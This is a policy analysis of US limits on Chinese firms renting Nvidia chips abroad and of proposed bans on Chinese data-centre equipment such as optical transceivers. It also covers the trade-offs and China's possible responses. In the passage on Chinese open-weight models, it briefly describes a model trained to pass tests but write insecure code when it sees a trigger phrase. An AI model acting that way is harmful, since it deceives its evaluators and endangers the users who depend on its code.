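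Chinese companies have also rented chips inside the United States. Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US* cites The Information's report that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle. Two unnamed people also told The Information that China Telecom had sought a similar arrangement with other cloud providers. Tan thinks Chinese companies generally prefer to rent in third countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily on its own soil.

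US officials may not have had a full picture either. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which cites Bloomberg, BIS's enforcement arm was still compiling a list of countries where Chinese firms use American chips remotely and a separate list of countries with black markets that move the chips into China.

### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case involves both renting and suspected smuggling. CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), found that in three years the company went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips. Keeping the chips in Southeast Asia and renting them to Chinese companies would generally have been legal before November 2026, but sending them to China without a licence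 would have been illegal throughout.

The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed that they began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing "suspicious activity". *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Officials later inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time, before the Justice Department took charge of a criminal investigation. Since February 2025, Singapore has separately been investigating possible false declarations in server purchases.

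Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in a December 2025 statement that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out inspections and reviews over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia has said that it investigated and "debunked" the claims of diversion, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). But Nvidia has an interest in the matter, because it sold the chips and in November 2026 opened an investigation into Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, who had acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang.

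The American agencies have not publicly endorsed Megaspeed's account of the inspections. In December 2026 the Justice Department charged an executive, who had worked with Megaspeed, with redirecting Nvidia chips to China (Holt, 2026, *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips*). No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

A headline in The Information links Alice Huang to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. Johnson cites $12 billion for Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia, but only some of those chips may have gone to China. Neither figure measures how much computing Chinese companies rented from Megaspeed.

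An inspector who visits a data centre can count its chips and check their serial numbers, which provides useful evidence about smuggling. To find out who uses the chips, the inspector needs customer contracts and usage records, and there may be a reseller between the operator and the real customer. The New York Times reported such an arrangement in the Malaysian state of Johor, where a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf.

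### What Chinese developers expect to lose

Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, releases a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed people quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times. Section 744.24 does not cut off all overseas computing. Moonshot can still rent below the threshold, seek a BIS licence for a larger contract and, apparently, use American sites.

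The rule did change Moonshot's plans quickly. The company scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre in the week BIS announced the rule, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The money would have covered about 1,900 chips at the roughly $80,000 per chip that Tencent agreed to pay, although the two contracts may have run for different periods.

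Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One source in the Reuters story blamed the delay partly on American developers' defences against distillation, and said the new chip restrictions could push the release into 2027. The delay therefore began before the restrictions could have had much effect, so not all of it can be attributed to them.

Some developers may have turned to chips inside China. Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers containing Nvidia's B300, which the United States does not allow companies to sell in China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the deal would have covered about 256 chips. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records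 show*, describes records of Chinese universities under US restrictions obtaining Nvidia chips. These cases involve the physical supply of chips, so stricter checks on cloud customers abroad would not have prevented them.

### Four kinds of deployment

Officials often speak of China "deploying" AI on American technology. The word can describe several arrangements with different dangers, since the model, chips, operator and other equipment in the data centre may each come from a different country.

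| Arrangement | Main fear | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company runs its model on rented US chips | It gains users and revenue with computing it could not buy | Section 744.24, for large rentals outside the United States |
| US or third-country company runs a Chinese open-weight model on US chips | Hidden flaws or political bias in the model, and dependence on its developer | No general rule; the ICTS powers might apply |
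| US model runs in a data centre that also holds Chinese equipment | Theft of weights or user data, or sabotage | The Covered List in the United States; licence conditions abroad |
| Any model runs on Chinese chips outside China | Huawei gains customers, and Washington loses influence over data centres | BIS's 2025 guidance on Ascend chips |

#### A Chinese company on rented US chips

A developer that rents chips abroad to serve its users can keep its scarce chips in China for training. Serving users also earns revenue and lets the developer learn from how people use the model. Computing capacity limits this business. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

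Moonshot also approached European data centres, mainly for capacity to serve users, though it asked about training clusters as well (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*). Section 744.24 applies to both uses but will probably restrict training more, because serving users is easier to split among small sites.

#### A Chinese model run by someone else

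Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An American start-up can, for example, run Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia chips in Virginia and sell a service built on it. Alibaba rents no computing power and need not see any of the users' data.

Chinese models grew from 1 percent of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent at the end of 2025, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (*China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, 2026). These percentages closely resemble figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. If they come from there, they cover only OpenRouter's customers, and the Chinese share approached 30 percent only in some weeks. CNAS also counts more than 700 million downloads of Qwen models, but one user may download a model many times and never use it.

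CNAS is mainly concerned that AI software is very hard to audit. A developer could train a model to behave normally in tests but write insecure code when given a particular phrase. Neither replacing Chinese hardware nor checking customers' nationality would remove such behaviour.

Section 744.24 does not apply when an American or Dutch company runs a Chinese developer's model for its own business. It might apply if a foreign data centre ran the model on the developer's behalf, since the rule covers computing provided "to or for" restricted companies. The FCC's equipment approvals do not cover model weights. Commerce's ICTS powers cover software from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, so the department could try to restrict particular models, but people could still download copies from abroad.

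Limits on renting may even encourage this arrangement. If a Chinese developer cannot get enough chips to serve foreign users, it can publish its weights and let foreign companies run the model for them, giving up revenue but keeping its influence.

#### A US model beside Chinese equipment

When OpenAI or Anthropic runs a model in a building with Chinese-made power transformers, the danger depends on what each component can read or switch off. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which banning hardware by origin directly addresses the feared harm.

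The existing equipment rules have large gaps in the United States and abroad, so much of the protection comes from the operator's own limits on staff and outgoing data.

#### Chinese chips abroad

The US fears that if a Malaysian company runs a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei will earn money to improve its chips, and the company will no longer need to accept American conditions on its customers and security. China would not gain access to American computing through this arrangement.

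Whether the model is Chinese matters little, because an operator could also adapt an American open-weight model to Ascend chips. BIS's warning about those chips may discourage buyers, but section 744.24 does not cover a data centre that uses no controlled American technology. The danger is still mostly in the future. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. Malaysia's abandoned Ascend project would have been a small exception at most.

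### Can Chinese chips replace the rentals?

Supporters of restrictions argue that Chinese developers rent American chips because domestic ones are too few and too slow. McGuire's analysis gives the most detailed numbers for this claim, though its figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts based on the two companies' published plans for new chips and assumptions about how many each will make.

| Year | Huawei AI chips, central assumption | Huawei AI chips, high assumption | Nvidia AI chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high assumption |
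|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | About 5 percent |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 4 percent |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | About 2 percent |

Huawei's share falls while its output grows because Nvidia's chips improve faster. McGuire calculates that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025 and will be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. The chips Huawei planned for 2026 had weaker specifications than its existing Ascend 910C. McGuire suggests that Chinese factories were struggling to make the better design, although Huawei might also have chosen a chip that was easier to mass-produce.

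Memory is another bottleneck. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million AI dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, in 2025. But it expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because Huawei could not get enough high-bandwidth memory.

DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on paper, so the 15,000 B200s in Tencent's rental contract would match roughly 57,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is about one-seventh of Huawei's 2025 output under McGuire's central assumption. A Chinese company that lost such a contract could not easily replace the computing power with Chinese chips without taking them from other users.

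McGuire's comparison leaves out other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon. It also compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output, which exaggerates the practical problem because Chinese developers need only enough chips for their own models.

The signs of shortage from 2026 still support the main claim. Moonshot turned customers away in July, when it could still legally rent abroad. Downing reports that a rack of B300 chips reached $2.8 million on the black market in November. Buyers would have little reason to pay that if they could get enough comparable Chinese chips.

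### Does denying rentals slow Chinese AI?

Because of the shortage, losing large rentals will probably slow Chinese developers over the next year or two, but the size of the effect is much harder to estimate. Developers can respond by using their chips more efficiently. Z.AI says that its GLM-5.4, released in November with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size because of a new design. Even a smaller improvement than the company claims would offset some of the lost computing.

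Chinese developers can also make up for some of the chip shortage through distillation, which means training their models on other models' answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated distillation of American models (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). American developers are now restricting distillation, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes this as happening at the same time as the tightening of chip access. A slowdown in Chinese AI development in 2027 would therefore not by itself show that the rental rule had worked.

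Chip sales to China approved by Washington could matter more than the rentals. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve exports of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could add in a year until 2028 or 2029. Measured by peak speed, that is nearly 90 times the computing power Tencent rents. The three million figure is hypothetical, and Tan describes Beijing's response to the offer as lukewarm. Still, licensing sales on anything like this scale would undo most of the effect of restricting rentals.

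#### Revenue and oversight

Opponents of the restrictions say the United States gives up money and information. Some Asian data centres have lost business, and operators are looking for American customers to take capacity they had meant for Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The price of renting a B300 fell only 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, which suggests that other customers still want most of the chips. Operators with long Chinese contracts may therefore lose more than Nvidia, which can sell to buyers elsewhere.

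The new licence requirements for particular countries may cost Nvidia more in the short term. By 1 December, Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). The suspension also affects buyers with no Chinese customers.

The oversight argument is that a Chinese company using an American cloud leaves traces that US intelligence can study. Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Providers say they generally do not monitor what customers run, but they are technically able to.

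This is a good reason to hesitate before closing American sites to Chinese customers, but a weaker objection to section 744.24. A Malaysian operator with Nvidia chips may give US intelligence much less access than an American one, and Tan thinks Chinese companies choose such operators partly for that reason. If the rule pushes some of these companies towards data centres in Virginia, American agencies might learn more about Chinese AI but do less to slow it.

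#### Huawei's opportunity

Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an AFP story, expect the restrictions to limit China's access to chips in the short term and give Beijing another reason to develop its own. But Beijing already had strong reasons, and according to Tan it was already requiring technology companies to use more domestic chips. Huawei's immediate problem is making enough chips, which extra domestic demand cannot quickly solve. Losing access to rented chips could help Huawei more slowly, by forcing more engineers to write and improve software for its Ascend chips.

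Tan warns that the cost of checking customers may lead foreign operators to choose Chinese chips. The danger is greatest in Southeast Asia, where Tan expects the market for rented data centre space to grow 42 percent faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. But Tan also says that Chinese suppliers have very few chips to export. A Malaysian operator that loses its Chinese tenants in 2027 will probably find it easier to rent its Nvidia chips to another customer than to replace them with Huawei chips.

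Tan gives another reason for waiting, which is that Washington can cut off cloud computing only once. If it does so early, Chinese companies will have adapted by the time their AI becomes more threatening. But waiting lets these companies train models on rented chips, and they keep those models after the rental ends. BIS has kept some leverage because it can approve or refuse individual licences under section 744.24, but Chinese developers that expect refusals will start adapting anyway.

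## What a ban would cost and how China could respond

A ban on Chinese equipment would first hurt the American companies that buy it, whereas a licence refusal by BIS under section 744.24 deprives a Chinese company of computing power. The harm to American buyers would depend on how much of each kind of equipment is Chinese and how soon other suppliers could make it.

### The Chinese share of transceivers

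Published estimates of China's share of the transceiver market differ mainly because they cover different things. According to Counterpoint Research, Chinese companies make nearly two-thirds of the world's units but earn about 60 percent of the revenue from modules used in data communication. Cignal AI's estimate is also about 60 percent, but it covers data-communication optical components sold by companies headquartered in China. The 56 percent in TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026) is a forecast of manufacturing capacity, or what factories could produce under contract. The highest figure, from the Chinese business site Huxiu's *光被禁，雷声大雨点小？* (2026), covers only 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit-per-second transceivers, the two fastest types in wide use.

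| Chinese share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly two-thirds | Transceivers supplied worldwide, by number | Counterpoint Research |
| About 60 percent | Revenue from data-communication transceivers | Counterpoint Research |
| About 60 percent | Revenue from data-communication optical components | Cignal AI |
| 56 percent | Contract manufacturing capacity, forecast for 2026 | TrendForce |
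| 46 percent | Capacity of the Chinese exporters that serve North America | TrendForce |
| 65 to 70 percent | The market for 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules | Huxiu |

If Counterpoint's two figures cover the same modules, the average Chinese module sells for about a quarter less than the average module from elsewhere. Some of that gap may exist because Chinese suppliers sell simpler products. Under a ban, American buyers would have to pay the rest of the difference, even if other suppliers had enough modules to sell them.

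TrendForce's figure of 56 percent of world capacity counts Chinese manufacturers, some of whose factories are in Southeast Asia, although its headline refers to China. A ban on modules made in China would therefore affect less than 56 percent, while a ban on Chinese companies could affect the full 56 percent.

These are also shares of the world market, and none measures what American data centres buy, though Cignal AI's figures for Innolight give some idea. The company earned $2.6 billion from data-communication optics in the first quarter of 2026, 34 percent of the world total, and did over 60 percent of its business with large American cloud companies. Those companies' purchases from Innolight alone would therefore come to about a fifth of the world market.

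### Servers, transformers and batteries

US import data is the best guide for other equipment, although it covers goods for every use, not just data centres. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, from the Coalition for a Prosperous America, compiles the figures. The coalition lobbies for American manufacturers and wants more protection from imports, but not all of its figures support alarm about China.

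| Equipment | US imports from all countries, 2025 | China's share, 2020 | China's share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and other computers | $253 billion | 51 percent | 4 percent |
| Transformers | $35 billion | 27 percent | 10 percent |
| Switchgear | $22 billion | 14 percent | 6 percent |
| Lithium-ion batteries | $20 billion | 44 percent | 59 percent |

The United States still imports more than 95 percent of its servers, but Mexico and Taiwan now supply most of them. Tariffs and export controls moved final assembly out of China within five years. The table cannot show where the parts inside those servers came from, and a server assembled in Mexico may have a Chinese-made motherboard.

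The coalition reports that the United States imports 80 percent of its power transformers, but that figure covers imports from all countries. China accounts for 10 percent of transformer imports by value. The 10 percent figure may hide a growing dependence on large Chinese units, because the customs category also includes power converters, many of them small. American utilities imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022.

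Some Chinese transformers may also arrive through Vietnam. Between 2020 and 2025, Chinese transformer exports to Vietnam rose by $1.5 billion, and Vietnamese exports to the United States rose by almost the same amount. The coalition considers this a sign that traders are relabelling Chinese goods to avoid tariffs. The similar increases do not prove this, because Vietnam also needs transformers for its own grid. Even if every transformer from Vietnam were really Chinese, China's share would rise only to about 16 percent.

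Batteries are the clearest case of dependence. China supplies most of the lithium-ion batteries that the United States imports, and it makes 99 percent of the cathode material for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the usual type for storing power at data centres. American factories are starting to make these batteries, but they have no large supplier of the cathode material outside China. A rule based only on where a battery was assembled would leave that dependence in place.

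A ban on Chinese power equipment would cause more trouble by delaying construction than by raising prices. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10 percent of the cost of building a data centre, so operators could afford to pay more for it. But some large transformers already take up to five years to arrive. Builders expect to delay or cancel almost half of the American data centres planned for 2026, and shortages of power equipment are one of the main reasons. Crusoe, which is building a campus for OpenAI in Texas, has resorted to refurbishing transformers from closed power plants.

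### How quickly others could replace Chinese transceivers

Counterpoint doubts that the American manufacturers Coherent and Lumentum could replace the output of Innolight and Eoptolink within 12 to 24 months. Cignal AI thinks Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer that could expand, would need years to replace the three most exposed Chinese companies. Coherent also has some factories in China, so a rule based on place of production could reduce its output too.

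Applied Optoelectronics, an American manufacturer, recently agreed to supply a large cloud company with 800-gigabit transceivers and lasers from December 2026 to December 2030. The customer has committed to $2.2 billion over the four years, less than Innolight earns in a quarter. Applied Optoelectronics and the customer are discussing more than $10 billion, but the larger sum depends partly on factory capacity that the manufacturer has yet to bring into use, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AOI’s Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes*.

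Buyers would have little spare supply to draw on in the meantime. Demand for high-speed optics already exceeds supply by roughly 30 percent because of a shortage of laser chips, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained*. Cignal AI thinks assembly and testing would be the harder constraint under a ban, because laser makers are already expanding. This seems right for the additional shortage a ban would cause. Lumentum and Coherent sell lasers to Chinese module makers, and if those makers lost their American customers, other assemblers could buy the lasers. Those assemblers would still need clean rooms, machines that align the optics to within nanometres, and the customer's approval of each new module.

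The same trade means that a ban would at first cost some American suppliers money. Broadcom and Marvell would lose the Chinese companies' orders for signal processors until other assemblers could use the chips. A Shanghai Securities News report on the proposal, *海外政策猜想引发光通信大跌！最新解读：影响可控* (2026), said that American parts account for a considerable share of the material cost of future high-end modules.

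Chinese-owned factories in Southeast Asia could fill much of the gap if the rule allowed it. Innolight's plants outside China can already supply the American market, so a ban based on where a transceiver is made might cost buyers little, but it would leave Chinese companies in control of the design. A ban based on the company's nationality would be stronger but more expensive, because it would remove the Thai and Malaysian supply as well.

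A new technology, co-packaged optics, could complicate both versions. It puts the part that converts signals to light in the same package as the switch chip, so operators need fewer plug-in modules. Huxiu expects this to make a ban hard to apply, because there would be no separate module to identify at the border. TrendForce thinks the restrictions could extend to the built-in parts, because the FCC could refuse to authorise the whole switch.

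### Who would pay

Counterpoint expects most of the burden to fall on Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google, which would pay more for transceivers and might have to wait several quarters to open new clusters. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* quotes two makers of networking equipment warning that a ban could derail the construction boom.

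Waiting for transceivers could cost more than the transceivers themselves. In late November, an Nvidia B300 chip rented for $7.19 an hour. At that price, an operator would lose about $155 million in revenue if 10,000 of them stood idle for 90 days. John Miller of ITI, the technology trade association, told Reuters that many cloud companies have already bought the AI chips for their next data centres and could not use them without transceivers. He said a ban could arguably halt construction.

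Microsoft and several other companies took this argument to the White House in the weeks after the August report, according to *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Microsoft has 35 data centres under construction in the United States and 134 more planned. These companies have an interest in cheap Chinese parts, and a halt is the worst case. The August draft covered only new models, so operators could have kept buying approved ones. But Counterpoint and Cignal AI, which sell market research across the industry, also expect higher prices and delays.

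The effect of a ban depends heavily on what officials mean by "new". Cignal AI points out that suppliers constantly revise their 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules, often to reduce costs, and that the FCC could treat each revision as a new model. Operators would then lose access to improved versions of the modules they are installing now.

Officials have since considered a much milder version. Two of Reuters' sources said in November that the ban might apply only to modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second. Morgan Stanley does not expect production of these to increase until 2028, or operators to install them widely until 2029. American manufacturers would therefore have two or three years to build factories. Data centres could keep buying the current Chinese models, but any backdoor risk in those models would remain.

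Congress is considering another limited option, a bipartisan bill introduced in September that would keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive government systems. The government would bear the cost of this restriction, and most commercial data centres could carry on as before.

The Trump administration has already exempted transceivers once, from its 2025 tariffs, because of the cost to American buyers. Huxiu attributes the exemption to strong lobbying by cloud companies.

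There is no comparable official estimate of the cost of a transceiver ban. A study of the FCC's existing bans shows how much the choice of test can matter. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, estimated that the FCC's 2026 restrictions on drones, routers, inverters, robots and listed companies' components would cost American businesses $5.3 billion over five years, or $7.7 billion if the FCC adopted its further proposals. The FCC estimated $489 million, but only for the rules adopted on 22 July.

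About $4.4 billion of CCIA's total comes from bans on equipment made anywhere outside the United States. In *The Supply Chain Costs of the FCC’s 2026 Covered List Regime*, the group calculates that allowing production in friendly countries would save $4.3 billion. On these figures, excluding only China would cost very little. However, CCIA has reason to favour a narrow rule. The result also would not apply to transceivers, because so much of the supply is Chinese that even a China-only ban would be expensive.

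### The reaction in August 2026

On 5 August, the day after the Reuters story about the reported ban, Innolight's shares fell by as much as 14 percent according to Bloomberg, or 16 percent according to the South China Morning Post, both cited in *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (Stanciuc, 2026). They recovered about half of that fall and closed down 7.27 percent. The sell-off across the sector came to US$19.1 billion, according to the headline of *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026). Huxiu blamed some of the early panic on false reports that the ban had already taken effect.

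Among the suppliers, Innolight said the FCC had issued no relevant document, Eoptolink said it could not verify the report, and TFC, which makes optical components, said it was assessing the possible effects (TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026)).

Shares in some Chinese raw-material producers rose on the same day. Yunnan Germanium, which also makes indium phosphide, gained the maximum the exchange allows. Huxiu interpreted the gains as a bet that Beijing would retaliate by restricting materials that transceiver makers need.

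Investors remained nervous in October, when reports of the 3.2-terabit threshold appeared and shares in two Chinese makers of laser chips fell by 20 percent in a morning. The rule would affect products that hardly anyone will buy before 2028, so share prices are a poor guide to what a ban would cost. But they show that investors expect Chinese suppliers to depend on American customers for years.

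### The programme to remove Huawei and ZTE

The $1.9 billion that Congress provided for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment was far too little. The programme, which dates from 2020, pays smaller telecoms carriers, most of them rural. They first estimated the cost at about $1.8 billion but later requested $5.6 billion in their detailed applications. The FCC approved about $5 billion, which left a shortfall of $3.08 billion.

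For more than two years, the FCC could pay only about 40 percent of each carrier's approved costs. Some carriers delayed the work or warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the rest and repay it with the proceeds of a radio spectrum sale. Carriers were still replacing equipment in 2025, five years after the programme began.

This history is a good reason to distrust early cost estimates, including those for transceivers, but it is weaker evidence that the United States must ban Chinese transceivers before they become entrenched. Rural carriers had to replace radios on towers and the core systems that worked with them while keeping customers connected. A technician can replace a transceiver in minutes, and operators buy new ones whenever they move to a faster network. Removing Chinese transceivers in 2029 would probably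 be no harder than removing them today. The argument for acting early applies much better to transformers, which can stay in service for decades.

A transceiver ban would also affect far more of the market than the removal of Huawei equipment, because it could exclude roughly half of the world's transceiver manufacturing capacity. Cignal AI makes the same comparison, and values all the Huawei equipment ever deployed in the United States at only about $150 million. That figure is hard to reconcile with a $5 billion removal programme, even though the programme also covered ZTE equipment and labour, and Cignal AI may have counted only some types of equipment.

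### Is dependence the danger, or a reason to hold back?

The Foundation for American Innovation calls transceivers a hidden point of Chinese leverage. On this view, Beijing could stop deliveries during a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, and leave American companies unable to finish new data centres. The US government used similar reasoning in its security finding on inverters, which cited the "lack of a secure U.S. supply chain", according to Keller and Heckman's *Communications and Technology Alert*. This concern about dependence would be valid even if no Chinese inverter contained a backdoor.

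Opponents of a ban also accept that the United States depends on China, but they argue that if Beijing can do serious harm by withholding supplies, Washington should avoid giving it a reason to do so until other suppliers are ready. China's embassy told Reuters in August that the country would take "all necessary measures" if American action caused material harm to its interests.

Both sides can cite the dispute over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks, some car factories had to stop production. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that the White House allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China that summer, and that China agreed in return to sell rare earths and magnets to the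 United States. In October, after Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced much broader controls. China then postponed those controls as part of the truce that Reuters' sources linked to the shelved restrictions on data centre equipment.

The episode shows that China is willing to withhold supplies in response to American measures, and that doing so can win concessions. Supporters of a ban would say that the United States should therefore end its dependence before another dispute arises. Opponents would say that a ban could itself provoke a dispute.

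China earns little from rare earth exports, so it can harm foreign manufacturers cheaply by withholding them. Withholding transceivers would cost it much more, because Innolight and Eoptolink earned 87 and 78 percent of their 2024 revenue outside China, mostly in North America. The damage would also be slow, because existing data centres would keep running as long as they had spares. The main effect would be on new construction.

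Beijing would therefore be more likely to respond to a ban by restricting materials. High-speed lasers are made on wafers of indium phosphide, which China placed under export licensing in February 2025. By mid-2026 the price of a six-inch wafer had risen from about $1,400 to $5,000, according to Borecraft's *China’s InP export trickle leaves the AI optics bottleneck intact* (2026), a blog post. The post also reports that China approved exports of about 4,000 wafers in May, the first batch of the year. According to Cignal AI, rare earth controls could also cut off supplies of optical isolators, small parts that stop light from reflecting back into a laser.

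Backup power is similarly exposed. Lead-acid batteries meet about 90 percent of American demand for uninterruptible power supplies, including those in data centres, and they need antimony. China has banned antimony exports to the United States once before. In July 2025 it restricted exports of technology for making lithium iron phosphate cathodes.

A ban on finished Chinese transceivers would leave American manufacturers exposed if China withheld the materials they need. Coherent and Lumentum would need more indium phosphide to replace Innolight's output, just when Beijing had most reason to withhold it. Anyone who considers dependence the main danger should therefore want new sources of these materials before a ban, or at least at the same time.

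A ban could still help create those sources, because manufacturers may not build expensive factories while customers can buy cheaper Chinese modules. But Cignal AI doubts that manufacturers will invest unless they trust Washington not to change the rules again in six months. Funding and long-term purchase contracts would give them a more dependable reason to expand. Electronics360 reports that Coherent has signed a letter of intent for money from the CHIPS Act, the US semiconductor subsidy programme. Announcing a ban on 3.2-terabit modules now could also encourage manufacturers to expand, provided that officials did not bargain it away before 2028.

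### China's own bans on American equipment

China has restricted American equipment on much the same grounds. In May 2023 its internet regulator announced that products from the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator described the risks as relatively serious but published no technical evidence. The decision came seven months after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and many analysts considered it retaliation. By October 2025 Micron was planning to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China, according to Reuters.

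The next dispute concerned Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules. In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed sales to resume, Chinese officials asked Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors. They said American AI experts had revealed that someone could shut the chip down remotely or use it to track a customer's location. Nvidia said its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

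Nobody has published evidence that the H20 contains such a function. The suspicion had some basis in American politics, because members of Congress had proposed in May that exported AI chips be required to verify their location, but the proposal was not evidence that the chips already could. Still, Nvidia faces the same problem as a Chinese transceiver maker, since neither can easily prove that a complex device has no hidden function.

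Beijing also had a commercial reason to encourage doubts about the H20. During the security review, officials urged Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and asked Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent why they wanted American ones. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its next model on Huawei chips and failed, which delayed the model's release.

In November 2025 Reuters reported a much broader restriction. Chinese regulators had told data centres that receive state money to use only domestic AI chips, and projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The government did not publish the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, report claims*. It covered Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips whether or not anyone had found a fault in a particular model, so it was an origin-based ban like the American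 ones.

China accepted a considerable disadvantage, because its own chips are slower and in short supply. It limited that disadvantage by leaving privately funded data centres out of the order and letting Chinese companies rent American chips abroad. China could respond to a transceiver ban by extending the order to private data centres, but this would hurt Nvidia less than it once would have, since Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. With so few American AI chips left to exclude, China can put more pressure on the United States by restricting exports of materials than by banning more chips.
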